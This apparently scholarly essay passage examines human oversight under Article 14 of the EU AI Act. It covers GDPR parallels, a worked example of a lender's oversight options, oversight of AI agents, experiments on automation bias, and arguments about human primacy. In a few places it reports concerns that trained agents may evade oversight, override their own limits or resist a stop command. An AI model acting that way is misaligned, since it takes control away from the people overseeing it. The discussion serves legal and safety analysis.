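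The account fits the first four paragraphs of Article 14 better than the fifth, which contains a gate, the two-person check, even though the article is headed "Human oversight". Baum and Laux accept that one employee can hold both roles, and would presumably say that confirming a match is a different job from overseeing the system. But the legislators call both jobs oversight, and Baum and Laux state that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. Their distinction is therefore more useful for describing what the law requires than for proving what the legislators meant.

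### What data protection law does for the individual

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, does concern single decisions. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarises it as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR allows exceptions, but the person affected can then obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

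The *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) tested where such a decision begins. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, who then decide whether to grant loans. As Baum and Laux note, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This applies when the lender draws strongly on the score, so having a loan officer make the final decision does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The judgment moved the legally relevant moment earlier, but the rule still concerns one person and her score.

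Article 14, by contrast, gives the applicant no right and does not forbid a lender to automate all its decisions. Baum and Laux add that the two articles differ in the quality of oversight they require. On its wording, Article 22's test is whether a human was present in the decision chain, which an employee who rubber-stamps every refusal could satisfy. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a well-prepared person on the loop may protect applicants better than a bored person in the loop.

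The GDPR and the AI Act apply side by side, which is perhaps the best reason to read Article 14 as mainly about the system. A refused applicant can already demand human intervention under the GDPR and an explanation under Article 86. Neither right makes anyone responsible for noticing that the program has started to refuse applicants from a whole postcode. The power over single outputs in paragraph 4(d) still matters, because the right to human intervention would be useless if the employee who hears the complaint could not change the result.

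### Where "in any particular situation" comes from

The phrase that best supports the objection is older than the Act. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as three ways to achieve oversight. The Commission's 2019 communication defines each in a footnote.

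Human-in-the-loop means human intervention in every decision cycle, which is "in many cases" neither possible nor desirable, according to the footnote. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor its operation. Baum and Laux use this term more narrowly, since they classify ordinary design choices separately. Human-in-command, the broadest of the three, means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and can decide "when and how to use the system in any particular situation". The European Commission's examples are deciding not to use the system in a particular situation and being able to override one of its decisions.

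Article 14(4)(d) repeats much of this, requiring that the overseer be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or to override its output. The match is too close to be a coincidence, particularly since recital 7 says the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. So the words that seem to tie Article 14 to single decisions come from the guidelines' definition of the oversight mode furthest from checking every decision.

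This counts against the objection, but it does not establish the wide reading. The legislators kept only the part of the definition about using the system in a given case, and they narrowed "when and how to use the system" to a choice not to use it. They left out oversight of the system's overall activity and its effects on the economy and society. If they had included that oversight in Article 14, the argument that the article concerns collective human control would be much stronger.

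### A lender with 10,000 applications a day

An example with invented figures illustrates the practical differences between these arrangements. Suppose an online lender receives 10,000 loan applications a day and a program decides them all. Assume also that a reviewer needs two minutes per file and recognises every mistake she looks at, which is generous.

| Arrangement | Staff time per day | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
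|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision before it goes out (in the loop) | About 333 hours | Any single mistake | A pattern spread thinly over many reviewers' files |
| A person watches live figures and can stop the program (synchronous) | One person per shift | A sudden fault, before more decisions go out | A wrong decision that looks normal in the figures |
| A person reviews a random 200 decisions the next day (asynchronous) | Under 7 hours | A rise in the overall error rate | Nearly all of the previous day's mistakes |
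| The lender limits in advance what the program may decide (anticipatory) | Little, once the limits exist | Kinds of mistake that someone foresaw | Mistakes within the limits |

Checking everything would take 42 employees working eight hours a day. A lender that had to pay them would have little reason to buy the program.

Checking the daily sample of 200 files takes one employee a full working day. If the program gets 2% of applications wrong, she should find about 4 errors, and at 5% about 10. These counts vary by chance, so she needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If she sets it at 8 errors, she will raise a false alarm on about one day in twenty while the error rate is 2%. If the rate jumps to 5%, she will catch it on the first day almost four times out of five.

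This gives her good control of the program but almost no control over individual results. At an error rate of 2%, 200 people a day get the wrong answer, and she finds four of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for people "over the loop", who set objectives and review aggregate performance. That arrangement can handle large volumes but "sees individual harm late".

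Checking every file can also leave a fault in the program unnoticed. Suppose the program wrongly refuses everyone who has recently moved to the country, and 50 such people apply each day. With 42 reviewers, each sees about one of these files a day. They can correct each decision, but nobody learns that the program has a fault unless someone collects the corrections. The random sample would not help much either, since it contains an average of one newcomer a day. A table of refusal rates by length of residence, which is the kind of monitoring paragraph 4(a) describes, would expose the fault within a day. The lender could also have required the program to pass every applicant without a local credit history to an employee, provided that somebody had thought of newcomers beforehand.

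Wojdyło reads Article 14(4)(d) as requiring a person to review each case before the output takes effect if nobody can undo it afterwards. The example in his In Principle article is a program that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. Where the deployer can reverse the result, he considers it permissible to review only selected cases afterwards, such as those that people contest, and recommends testing other results at intervals. For the stop function in Article 14(4)(e), he does not rule out even looser, purely aggregate supervision, because the function's purpose may only be to correct the system for the future.

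On this reading, the lender could rely on sampling and complaints, since it can usually grant a refused loan later. But reversibility depends on the applicant's circumstances as well as the lender's software. Someone who needed the money by Friday to buy a flat gains nothing from a corrected decision on Monday. Wojdyło offers his view as one possible interpretation, and a regulator concerned about such cases could demand more checks before the lender sends refusals.

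He concludes that the Act imposes no general duty to keep a human in the loop. He finds that duty only for remote biometric identification and for programs that assess the risk of someone committing a crime, although a provider may decide that a particular system's risks call for it. If Article 14 were a rule about individual decisions, one would expect it to normally require a human in the loop.

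### Agents that take many fast steps

The lender's program produces something that everyone would call a decision. If the lender replaced it with an AI agent that collects documents, queries registers, writes to applicants, sets the interest rate and pays out the money, it would no longer be clear which step is the decision. For example, the agent might ask for a third payslip and the applicant might give up, in which case she gets no loan even though the agent never refused her one. Checking every step would also take a lot of time. If the agent takes 40 steps for each application, it takes 400,000 a day, and an employee who spent five seconds on each would need about 556 hours.

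Article 14 applies to this agent because assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but its provider has little official advice to follow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is hard to establish for such systems. The overseer must be able to follow the behaviour in real time, and someone must be able to halt or reverse it. Emergency shutdowns depend on knowing in advance which events should trigger them, and agents often meet unforeseen situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent an email or paid out a loan. Their point about triggers applies mainly to automatic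 shutdowns. A human can press a stop button for a reason no one wrote down beforehand, but only if she notices the problem in time, and at 400,000 steps a day she probably will not.

Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's disclosure rules too coarse to give firms that build agents the information they need. Such a firm often uses another company's model, and it must know that model in detail to explain the agent's behaviour to an overseer.

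In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose doing much of the overseer's work before the agent acts. They argue that approving each step would destroy the autonomy for which people use agents, and that reviewing overall patterns afterwards comes too late for harm that builds up gradually. The person in charge should therefore write a "normative agenda" in advance, setting out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh where the rules don't settle what to do, and the conditions under which it must hand a case back to a human.

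For the lender, the purpose might be to decide applications within two days. The agent might be free to offer loans up to €5,000, with no access to applicants' social media. It would have to weigh the hardship a refusal causes and hand over any case with contradictory documents. Afterwards, an employee would compare the agent's actions with the agenda and revise the agenda for the next round.

The distinction matters because each decision can be defensible even when the overall pattern is not. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Every meeting it declines clashes with something else or looks unimportant. Over a week, though, most of the declined requests come from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have approved of that pattern, but she could not have seen it from any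 single refusal.

Writing the agenda down does not make the agent follow it, so Baum and colleagues rely partly on training the agent to respond to it and partly on constraints inside and outside the agent, such as restrictions on its tools and monitors that interrupt it. The external constraints are close to what Recital 73 describes. They also matter because Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, may produce agents that evade oversight. A spending limit that the bank's payment system enforces still holds if the agent has learned to ignore its instructions.

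Baum and colleagues think limits set in advance are compatible with Article 14, and they match their requirements to the abilities in paragraph 4. For example, readable records of the agent's conduct serve monitoring, and the handover conditions help the overseer to intervene or stop the agent. None of the requirements is matched to the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, and they only partly cover paragraph 4(d). Tightening the agenda does not reverse a loan the agent has already made, so the employee has power over a particular situation only when the agent hands the case back. If Wojdyło is right about irreversible outputs, the agent should hand back every payout.

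They also acknowledge that a written agenda and regular inspections can create an illusion of control, in which the files are tidy but the oversight has no influence on what the agent does. They think their requirements make this easier to recognise but do not prevent it. From experience with agents so far, they conclude that current systems do not meet those requirements in any serious sense, and that organisations should put off high-risk uses that depend on them. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, which is that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the Act.

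Agents thus weaken both the objection and Article 14. A rule about single decisions is hard to apply to 400,000 small steps, so oversight of an agent can be effective only if it covers the agent's conduct as a whole. But the article's list of abilities is written for a system slow enough for a person to follow, and lawmakers who copied it into a rule for agents would have to add a provision on limits set in advance.

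### How far the objection holds

The objection mostly fails against a general requirement of human oversight while AI systems are in use. Article 14 already covers systems that make no decisions about individuals, and its provisions on monitoring and stopping apply to the system as a whole. A legislature could extend these provisions to other AI systems without changing their character. It would still have to decide when a person must review a case before the output takes effect, because Article 14 specifies this only for biometric identification.

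The objection is partly right about **control over the system**, but for the wrong reason. The stop button goes beyond individual decisions, but it ends only one deployer's use of a system and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Only Recital 73 addresses the possibility that a system might override its own limits, in a qualified, non-binding sentence about high-risk systems.

The objection is strongest against collective human control, although its premise is mistaken there too. Even read as a rule about whole systems, Article 14 does not address how many loans, or how much of the credit market, people should leave to machines. The 2019 definition of human-in-command covered a system's economic and societal impact, but the legislators left that part out of Article 14.

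## What experiments show about human overseers

Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce risk, so a rule modelled on it works only as well as its overseers do. Most research on overseers tests how well they decide whether to accept a machine's output. People often do this badly, for reasons that are fairly well understood. There is much less evidence on whether they can set limits for a system or shut it down.

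### Early doubts and a meta-analysis

In 2022 Ben Green examined policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), he argued that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do this effectively, without empirical evidence that oversight improves the results.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding measure. If a recruiter makes the right choice 70% of the time, a program 85%, and the two together 80%, the combination fails even though it beats the recruiter.

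For Article 14, the comparison with the program alone matters more, because the overseer is there to make the program safer. The results are discouraging. Wilson and colleagues report that combinations of people and AI lost performance where the AI had outperformed people, and gained where it had not. The combinations also did worse in decision tasks, such as those in hiring and lending, than when people were creating something. Average accuracy is a poor measure of risk, however, because an overseer who worsens a few good rankings but stops one disastrous fault may lower the average and still prevent serious harm.

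A follow-up, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that the field has neglected how people learn, which kept participants from adapting how they worked with the AI. An overseer who uses the same program for years might therefore do better than someone who uses it for an hour in a laboratory, as long as she finds out when she was wrong.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

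The experiment closest to the Act's high-risk uses comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose, with and without AI advice, between applicants.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game with real money. The researchers trained programs to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored both. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. About a third saw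 the fair program's grades, a third saw the generic program's, and the rest decided alone.

The professionals followed the fair program no more closely than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. This suggests that providers can't count on a warning on the login screen to satisfy Article 14. However, the participants also had a financial reason to disregard the warning, because following either program would have earned most of them more than their own choices did.

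The professionals often rejected the program's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice. Yet the advice still affected the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair program and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. People can therefore pass on a program's bias even if they often reject its advice.

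None of the professionals could have noticed this from their own 12 choices. The researchers found it by comparing hundreds of people, which supports monitoring a system's overall figures as well as its individual outputs.

In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

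### Supervising an agent that writes code

Overseeing an agent is harder than choosing between two applicants, because the agent delivers finished work that may look right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote short programs. Each person completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that the test missed. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it with their own inputs or question the agent.

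They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step | Tasks that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| A result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
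| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop came between the first two steps, where people checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown that the balance was not zero. An inspector who saw only an activity log would have concluded that participants oversaw the agent in nine of ten tasks.

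Knowledge of the subject helped. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, a bank should choose an overseer who knows recruitment rather than one who knows the software.

After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed also rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain. They seem to have stayed alert only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The researchers planted the defects, and success ranged from 8%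 to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate cannot predict how overseers would do in other jobs.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers take a similar shortcut at work, treating passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

### Why oversight fails

To correct a mistake, an overseer needs the relevant information, time to look at it, enough skill to recognise the problem, the willingness to contradict the machine and the authority to act. If each condition is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, she will correct only about 59% of mistakes.

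The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against taking such conditions for granted. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand control to a human in unusual cases. Others concern people, such as the belief that operators know what to do and can do it. The paper's cases and the experiments show how each condition can fail.

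An overseer may never see the figure that would reveal a fault, or may misread it. Explanations do not always help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with a program's advice. They chose less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. This is a problem for Article 14, because a provider may offer this kind of explanation to help overseers interpret an output.

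*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took a little more effort.

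In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator loses practice but still has to handle the cases that are too hard for the machine. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence comes from users' own accounts and studies of other kinds of AI use, so it remains uncertain how fast people lose the skills they need to oversee agents.

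In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy, including that of experienced radiologists, fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In the labelling experiment, people who thought well of AI corrected fewer of its errors.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers had too many cases, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

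A better interface can help with information and perhaps with time, but it cannot overrule a manager.

### The provider's warning and the deployer's workplace

The Act's division of responsibility fits the causes of automation bias poorly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act explicitly obliges only the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer has far more influence over most of the other causes, which include tiredness, workload, training, the social environment at work and whether people have to answer for their decisions. For example, a software firm can warn a bank's overseer about automation bias, but only the bank decides how many files she handles each day.

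Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes of automation bias. They read Article 14 together with Article 26, which requires competent, trained and supported overseers, and consider this reading plausible although Article 26 does not mention automation bias. They also reject the view that a provider has done enough once it has issued a warning, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

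Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision does not show that an overseer relied too much on the program, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. A high rate of agreement does not show it either. The EDPS mentions an audit that found that Spanish police officers followed 95% of the recommendations from VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The officers may have been deferring to the program, or the program may usually have been right. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check, for instance, whether the timestamps on an overseer's decisions suggest that she was not paying attention.

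An authority would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a program that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is too low if the provider has set 80% as the minimum for fairness. The deployer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has so far relied less on statistics than on context. It is then hard to say whether an overseer who accepted the list was biased.

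Automation bias is the only psychological bias that Article 14 names. A provider that concentrates on it may encourage overseers to reject good advice, which the Italian and German professionals did without encouragement. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the official standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including other biases. That would suit a general rule better than a fixed warning, because the main error differs from one workplace to another.

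### Giving overseers tasks they can do

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, advises organisations to define what they want from oversight, then match it to tasks that people do well. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* reports that she thinks people are not very good at checking whether a program's outputs are accurate, but can give those affected a hearing. Her commentary on Article 14 organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

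At the bank, this would mean that the overseer listens to the applicant who says the program misread his career, and has the power to change the result, instead of trying to verify 3,000 scores. However, this helps only applicants who complain, and someone else must look for faults that none of them can see.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight among three groups. Real-time overseers handle individual outputs. Developers monitor how the system performs over many cases and can retrain or redesign it, while compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A real-time overseer who finds a problem she cannot solve passes it on to the other groups. Article 14 does not give overseers the ability to retrain a system, so a deployer that wants this arrangement has to secure the developers' help, for example in its contract with the provider.

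The EDPS recommends several ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, or a second person can assess the case without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Airports use a system that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners whether they spotted them. This resembles the "forced error" mode in AESIA's guide to Article 14. The coding experiment gives such tests some support, since participants did better after feedback. But if alertness really fades after a single correct task, an annual training day will achieve little.

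### Stopping a system is a different task

These findings are a strong argument against a law requiring a person to approve every output of every AI system. Such a law would let many errors through and give the public false confidence. The findings are a much weaker argument against requiring that people be able to stop a system, because they can do that without knowing exactly what is wrong.

Participants in the coding experiment readily identified faulty code when they saw it fail the automatic test. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers more direct evidence from people who supervised agents on websites containing "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, for instance through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervising the agent made participants less likely to fall for the dark pattern. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. This caution left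 tasks unfinished and drew their attention away from the rest of the page.

People are worse at stopping a machine when they have only seconds. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. It also cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. A stop button therefore has to come with an alarm that someone will notice and enough time for them to react.

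Setting limits beforehand avoids the time pressure. Dhanorkar found that developers already set limits for agents, as well as planning the work with them, watching them and reviewing the results. The study did not measure how much harm these limits prevent, which would require an experiment comparing agents with and without them.

For **control over the system**, the main unknowns are whether an AI will obey a command to stop and whether its developers can correct it afterwards. Settling these questions takes technical tests of the AI itself, including tests in which it has a reason to resist, not experiments on people's attention. The experiments provide even less evidence about **collective human control**, although the loss of skill is indirectly relevant. If a country's officials could no longer assess a benefit claim, the country would struggle to take the task back from machines, even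 if its parliament voted to do so.

### Who takes the blame

A more hostile argument is that a duty people cannot fulfil does harm, because they can then be blamed when things go wrong. Green warned that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the damage. Fink describes civil servants who are formally responsible for decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them. The EDPS compares this to aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor training or a badly designed cockpit.

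Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used a program to compare welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generate debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check. Management had set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and blaming the staff would not have changed those targets.

On paper, the Act largely avoids this problem because it places oversight duties on providers and deployers and does not fine the bank's overseer for missing an error. In practice, the provider may still blame the bank, and the bank may blame its employee.

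Article 14's best defence against the blame-shifting argument is its requirement that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". If well-trained people with enough time cannot do so, the provider has not met Article 14, and the fault lies in the product. The argument is therefore strongest against laws that only require an organisation to name a responsible human. Lawmakers extending Article 14 could answer it by requiring providers to test what share of planted errors realistic overseers catch, and to publish the results. Those results would make it hard for a bank to blame an employee for missing an error that nine out of ten overseers in the test also missed.

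## Whether a principle of human primacy stands behind the rule

Testing overseers with planted errors can show how well they do their job, but not what lawmakers should do if the results are poor. Lawmakers could replace the overseers with a better safeguard, or keep them because they are human and accept some extra mistakes. The choice depends on why the law requires human oversight.

On the instrumental reading, oversight is a safety measure whose value depends on how much harm it prevents. On the primacy reading, Article 14 gives effect to human primacy, the principle that humans should hold final authority over AI even where this does not lower risk. Only the primacy reading would make the article evidence of a principle that covers AI in general, because lawmakers have no reason to extend a mere safety measure to a system that runs more safely without it.

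### The stated aim

Article 14(2) favours the instrumental reading, because the only aim it gives for oversight is reducing risk. It mentions neither autonomy nor human authority. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find the omission interesting, because legal scholars often describe oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy, and earlier EU policy documents also linked the two.

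They identify three aims of oversight that relate to fairness. An overseer can correct a system's bias and errors. She can also be held responsible, unlike an AI system, which has no legal personality, and she can bring empathy to a decision. Their example is a teacher who talks to a student with bad marks, learns that he looks after his siblings, and gives him more time. A grading program that applied the same standard to everyone would have penalised him.

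All three aims fit the instrumental reading, since in each the human is a means to a fairer result. Empathy comes closest to supporting human primacy, because Corrêa and colleagues consider it a distinctly human trait. But if a program could take the student's circumstances into account as well as the teacher does, fairness would no longer be a reason to prefer the teacher. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly serves these aims, in part because it has no provisions on how organisations should set up oversight or how long it should last.

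The Act's overall purpose also gives little support to a principle of human primacy. Recital 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives its aims as improving the internal market and promoting "human centric" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators based most of the Act on the EU's power to harmonise national rules for that market. A market law can still express a deeper principle, but anyone who claims that this one does has to find the principle somewhere other than in its purpose or legal basis.

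### Autonomy in the 2019 guidelines

People looking for a principle of human primacy usually turn to the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group. The guidelines start from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They develop these into seven requirements, of which the European Commission lists "human agency and oversight" first. This requirement means that AI systems should let people make informed decisions and that people should be able to oversee the systems.

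The guidelines base human oversight mainly on the principle of autonomy, although they list prevention of harm as a separate principle. In Article 14(2), the legislators kept the oversight but made its aim the prevention of harm. They may have rejected autonomy as the reason for oversight, or they may have taken it for granted and added a purpose that authorities can check.

In his In Principle article, Wojdyło argues that the human oversight duty derives from respect for human autonomy, and that the legislators chose "vesting primacy in humans" despite doubts about whether people can supervise machines that exceed their abilities. In his view, AI should strengthen people's abilities without subordinating or controlling them, and humans should keep the final say over its use.

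However, his defence of primacy partly depends on the factual claim that only humans can understand the broader context in which a system operates and identify the risks it poses. If that is the reason for human authority, the authority is justified only as long as the claim is true. Someone who believes in primacy as a principle would have to defend human authority even over a machine that understood the context better.

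### Recital 27

The legislators returned to the guidelines in Recital 27 of the Act. It defines human agency and oversight as developing and using AI as a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and works in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. This is the best evidence for the primacy reading in the Act itself, because the definition doesn't depend on a level of risk or a list of uses.

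But the legislators also limited its effect. They call the seven requirements "non-binding ethical principles" and recall them "without prejudice" to the binding rules. Those who design and use AI models should apply the principles "when possible". The principles should "in any case" serve as a basis for codes of conduct, and the legislators encourage companies, researchers and standards bodies to consider them when developing voluntary practices.

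Recital 27 thus counts both for and against a general principle. The legislators had a definition of human control that covered all AI, and they approved of it, but they made oversight compulsory for high-risk systems and left the wider version largely to voluntary measures. A court could use the recital to interpret "effectively" in Article 14. It would be much harder for a court to use the recital to impose oversight on a system that the legislators chose to leave out.

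### The Declaration on Digital Rights

The European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022) has some of the broadest wording. The presidents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed it, committing to ensure that algorithmic systems "enable human supervision of all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights".

"All outcomes" covers far more than the high-risk list. A navigation app that sends a cyclist onto a motorway affects her safety, although it is probably not a high-risk system. The wording is otherwise narrower than it first appears. Systems only have to "enable" supervision, so nobody has to carry it out. The supervision also applies to outcomes rather than systems, so the text is about what happens to particular people and offers little support for control over the AI itself.

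For workers, the signatories went further and promised to ensure that human oversight "is guaranteed in important decisions". That promise is closer to a right to have a person involved, but it applies only at work.

The Declaration also includes an idea of autonomy. Its commitment on supervision is in a chapter called "Freedom of choice", next to a promise that AI will not pre-empt people's choices about matters such as health, education and employment. This autonomy belongs to the people who use the technology or live with its results, and they do not necessarily have more choice when an official can overrule a program.

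According to its preamble, the Declaration is declaratory and does not affect the content of legal rules or their application. It is a political commitment, and the European Commission monitors how well the EU and the member states keep it. The AI Act draws on it mainly through recital 7, which mentions it alongside the 2019 guidelines. The Declaration's influence is also clear elsewhere in the Act, for example in recital 6, which repeats almost word for word the Declaration's statement that AI should serve as a tool for people.

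Relying on recital 7 to support the primacy reading has a drawback, because the legislators were aware of the phrase "all outcomes" and still limited Article 14 to high-risk systems.

### A legal principle or an assumption about humans

Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto take a more generous view of these sources in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). They argue that human oversight is a legal norm in Article 14 and also a legal principle and an interpretative tool, as Recital 27 illustrates. The claim about interpretation is easy to accept. If a provider argued that a stop button that takes an hour to work still allows effective oversight, a judge could use Recital 27's reference to appropriate human control to reject the argument. The claim that human oversight is a legal principle is more doubtful because the legislators called the principles non-binding, although courts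 have their own ways of recognising general principles.

Schwemer and Koivisto question the principle. They criticise what they call a naïve assumption of "human exceptionalism" in EU technology law, under which people trust fellow humans and see machines as unknowable and unpredictable. Humans are flawed too, but their flaws are familiar. The danger is that the law protects bad practices because humans carry them out, and overlooks improvements that well-designed automation could bring. They ask whether the benchmark for human involvement should be the quality of decisions and the rate of errors, or "something else entirely".

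Error rates are the natural benchmark for the instrumental reading, but the primacy reading needs some other justification. In *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020), Riikka Koulu distinguishes instrumental reasons for human control, such as the need to hold somebody liable, from a more fundamental belief that the human element is indispensable in itself. She observes that legal scholars widely share this belief but seldom explain it at length.

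Koulu also examined three EU policy documents on AI from before the Act, looking for the problems they state and the ones they assume. She argued that their emphasis on oversight reflects broader fears of losing control, and that they ignore earlier research on how poorly people control automation. She warned that the basis for oversight becomes harder to challenge once oversight defines legal rights and duties. Article 14 has since made oversight a duty, and the debate has largely moved to how to comply with it.

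Her analysis explains how the legislators could have believed in human primacy without defending it in the text. However, this is weak evidence for a legal principle, because a court can apply a reason that the legislators gave but can do little with a fear that a scholar infers from policy papers.

In a second article, *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020), she warns that oversight could become "a value in itself", an empty procedure that justifies automation without protecting anyone. This is a problem for the primacy reading in particular, because if a human presence is valuable whatever it achieves, an organisation only has to put a person in place. On the instrumental reading, it would also have to show that this person prevents harm.

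### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines what the "something else" might be. He asks whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state grants them a benefit or coerces them. He considers only decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which there is enough past data to make good predictions, such as those on welfare and bail. This excludes many civil and criminal trials.

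He considers four possible justifications and finds none sufficient. The first is accuracy, but machines are often more accurate than people. In 2018, under public pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that identified defective water pipes. People then chose where to dig, and they found far fewer defective pipes than the program had.

A second justification is the individual's interest in taking part in the decision and hearing reasons for it. But public bodies often act without giving reasons. Huq's examples include police stops in the street and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. An inexperienced defendant may also find the criminal justice system as hard to understand as any algorithm.

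One could also object that a machine sorts people by category and does not reason about each of them. Huq replies that the way people design and use these programs makes the line between human and machine decisions less sharp than it seems. He thinks a claim to a human decision is about when people become involved, not whether they do. The last justification is the effect of machine decisions on society, particularly on who holds power, but he finds that this is not a sure basis for an individual right either.

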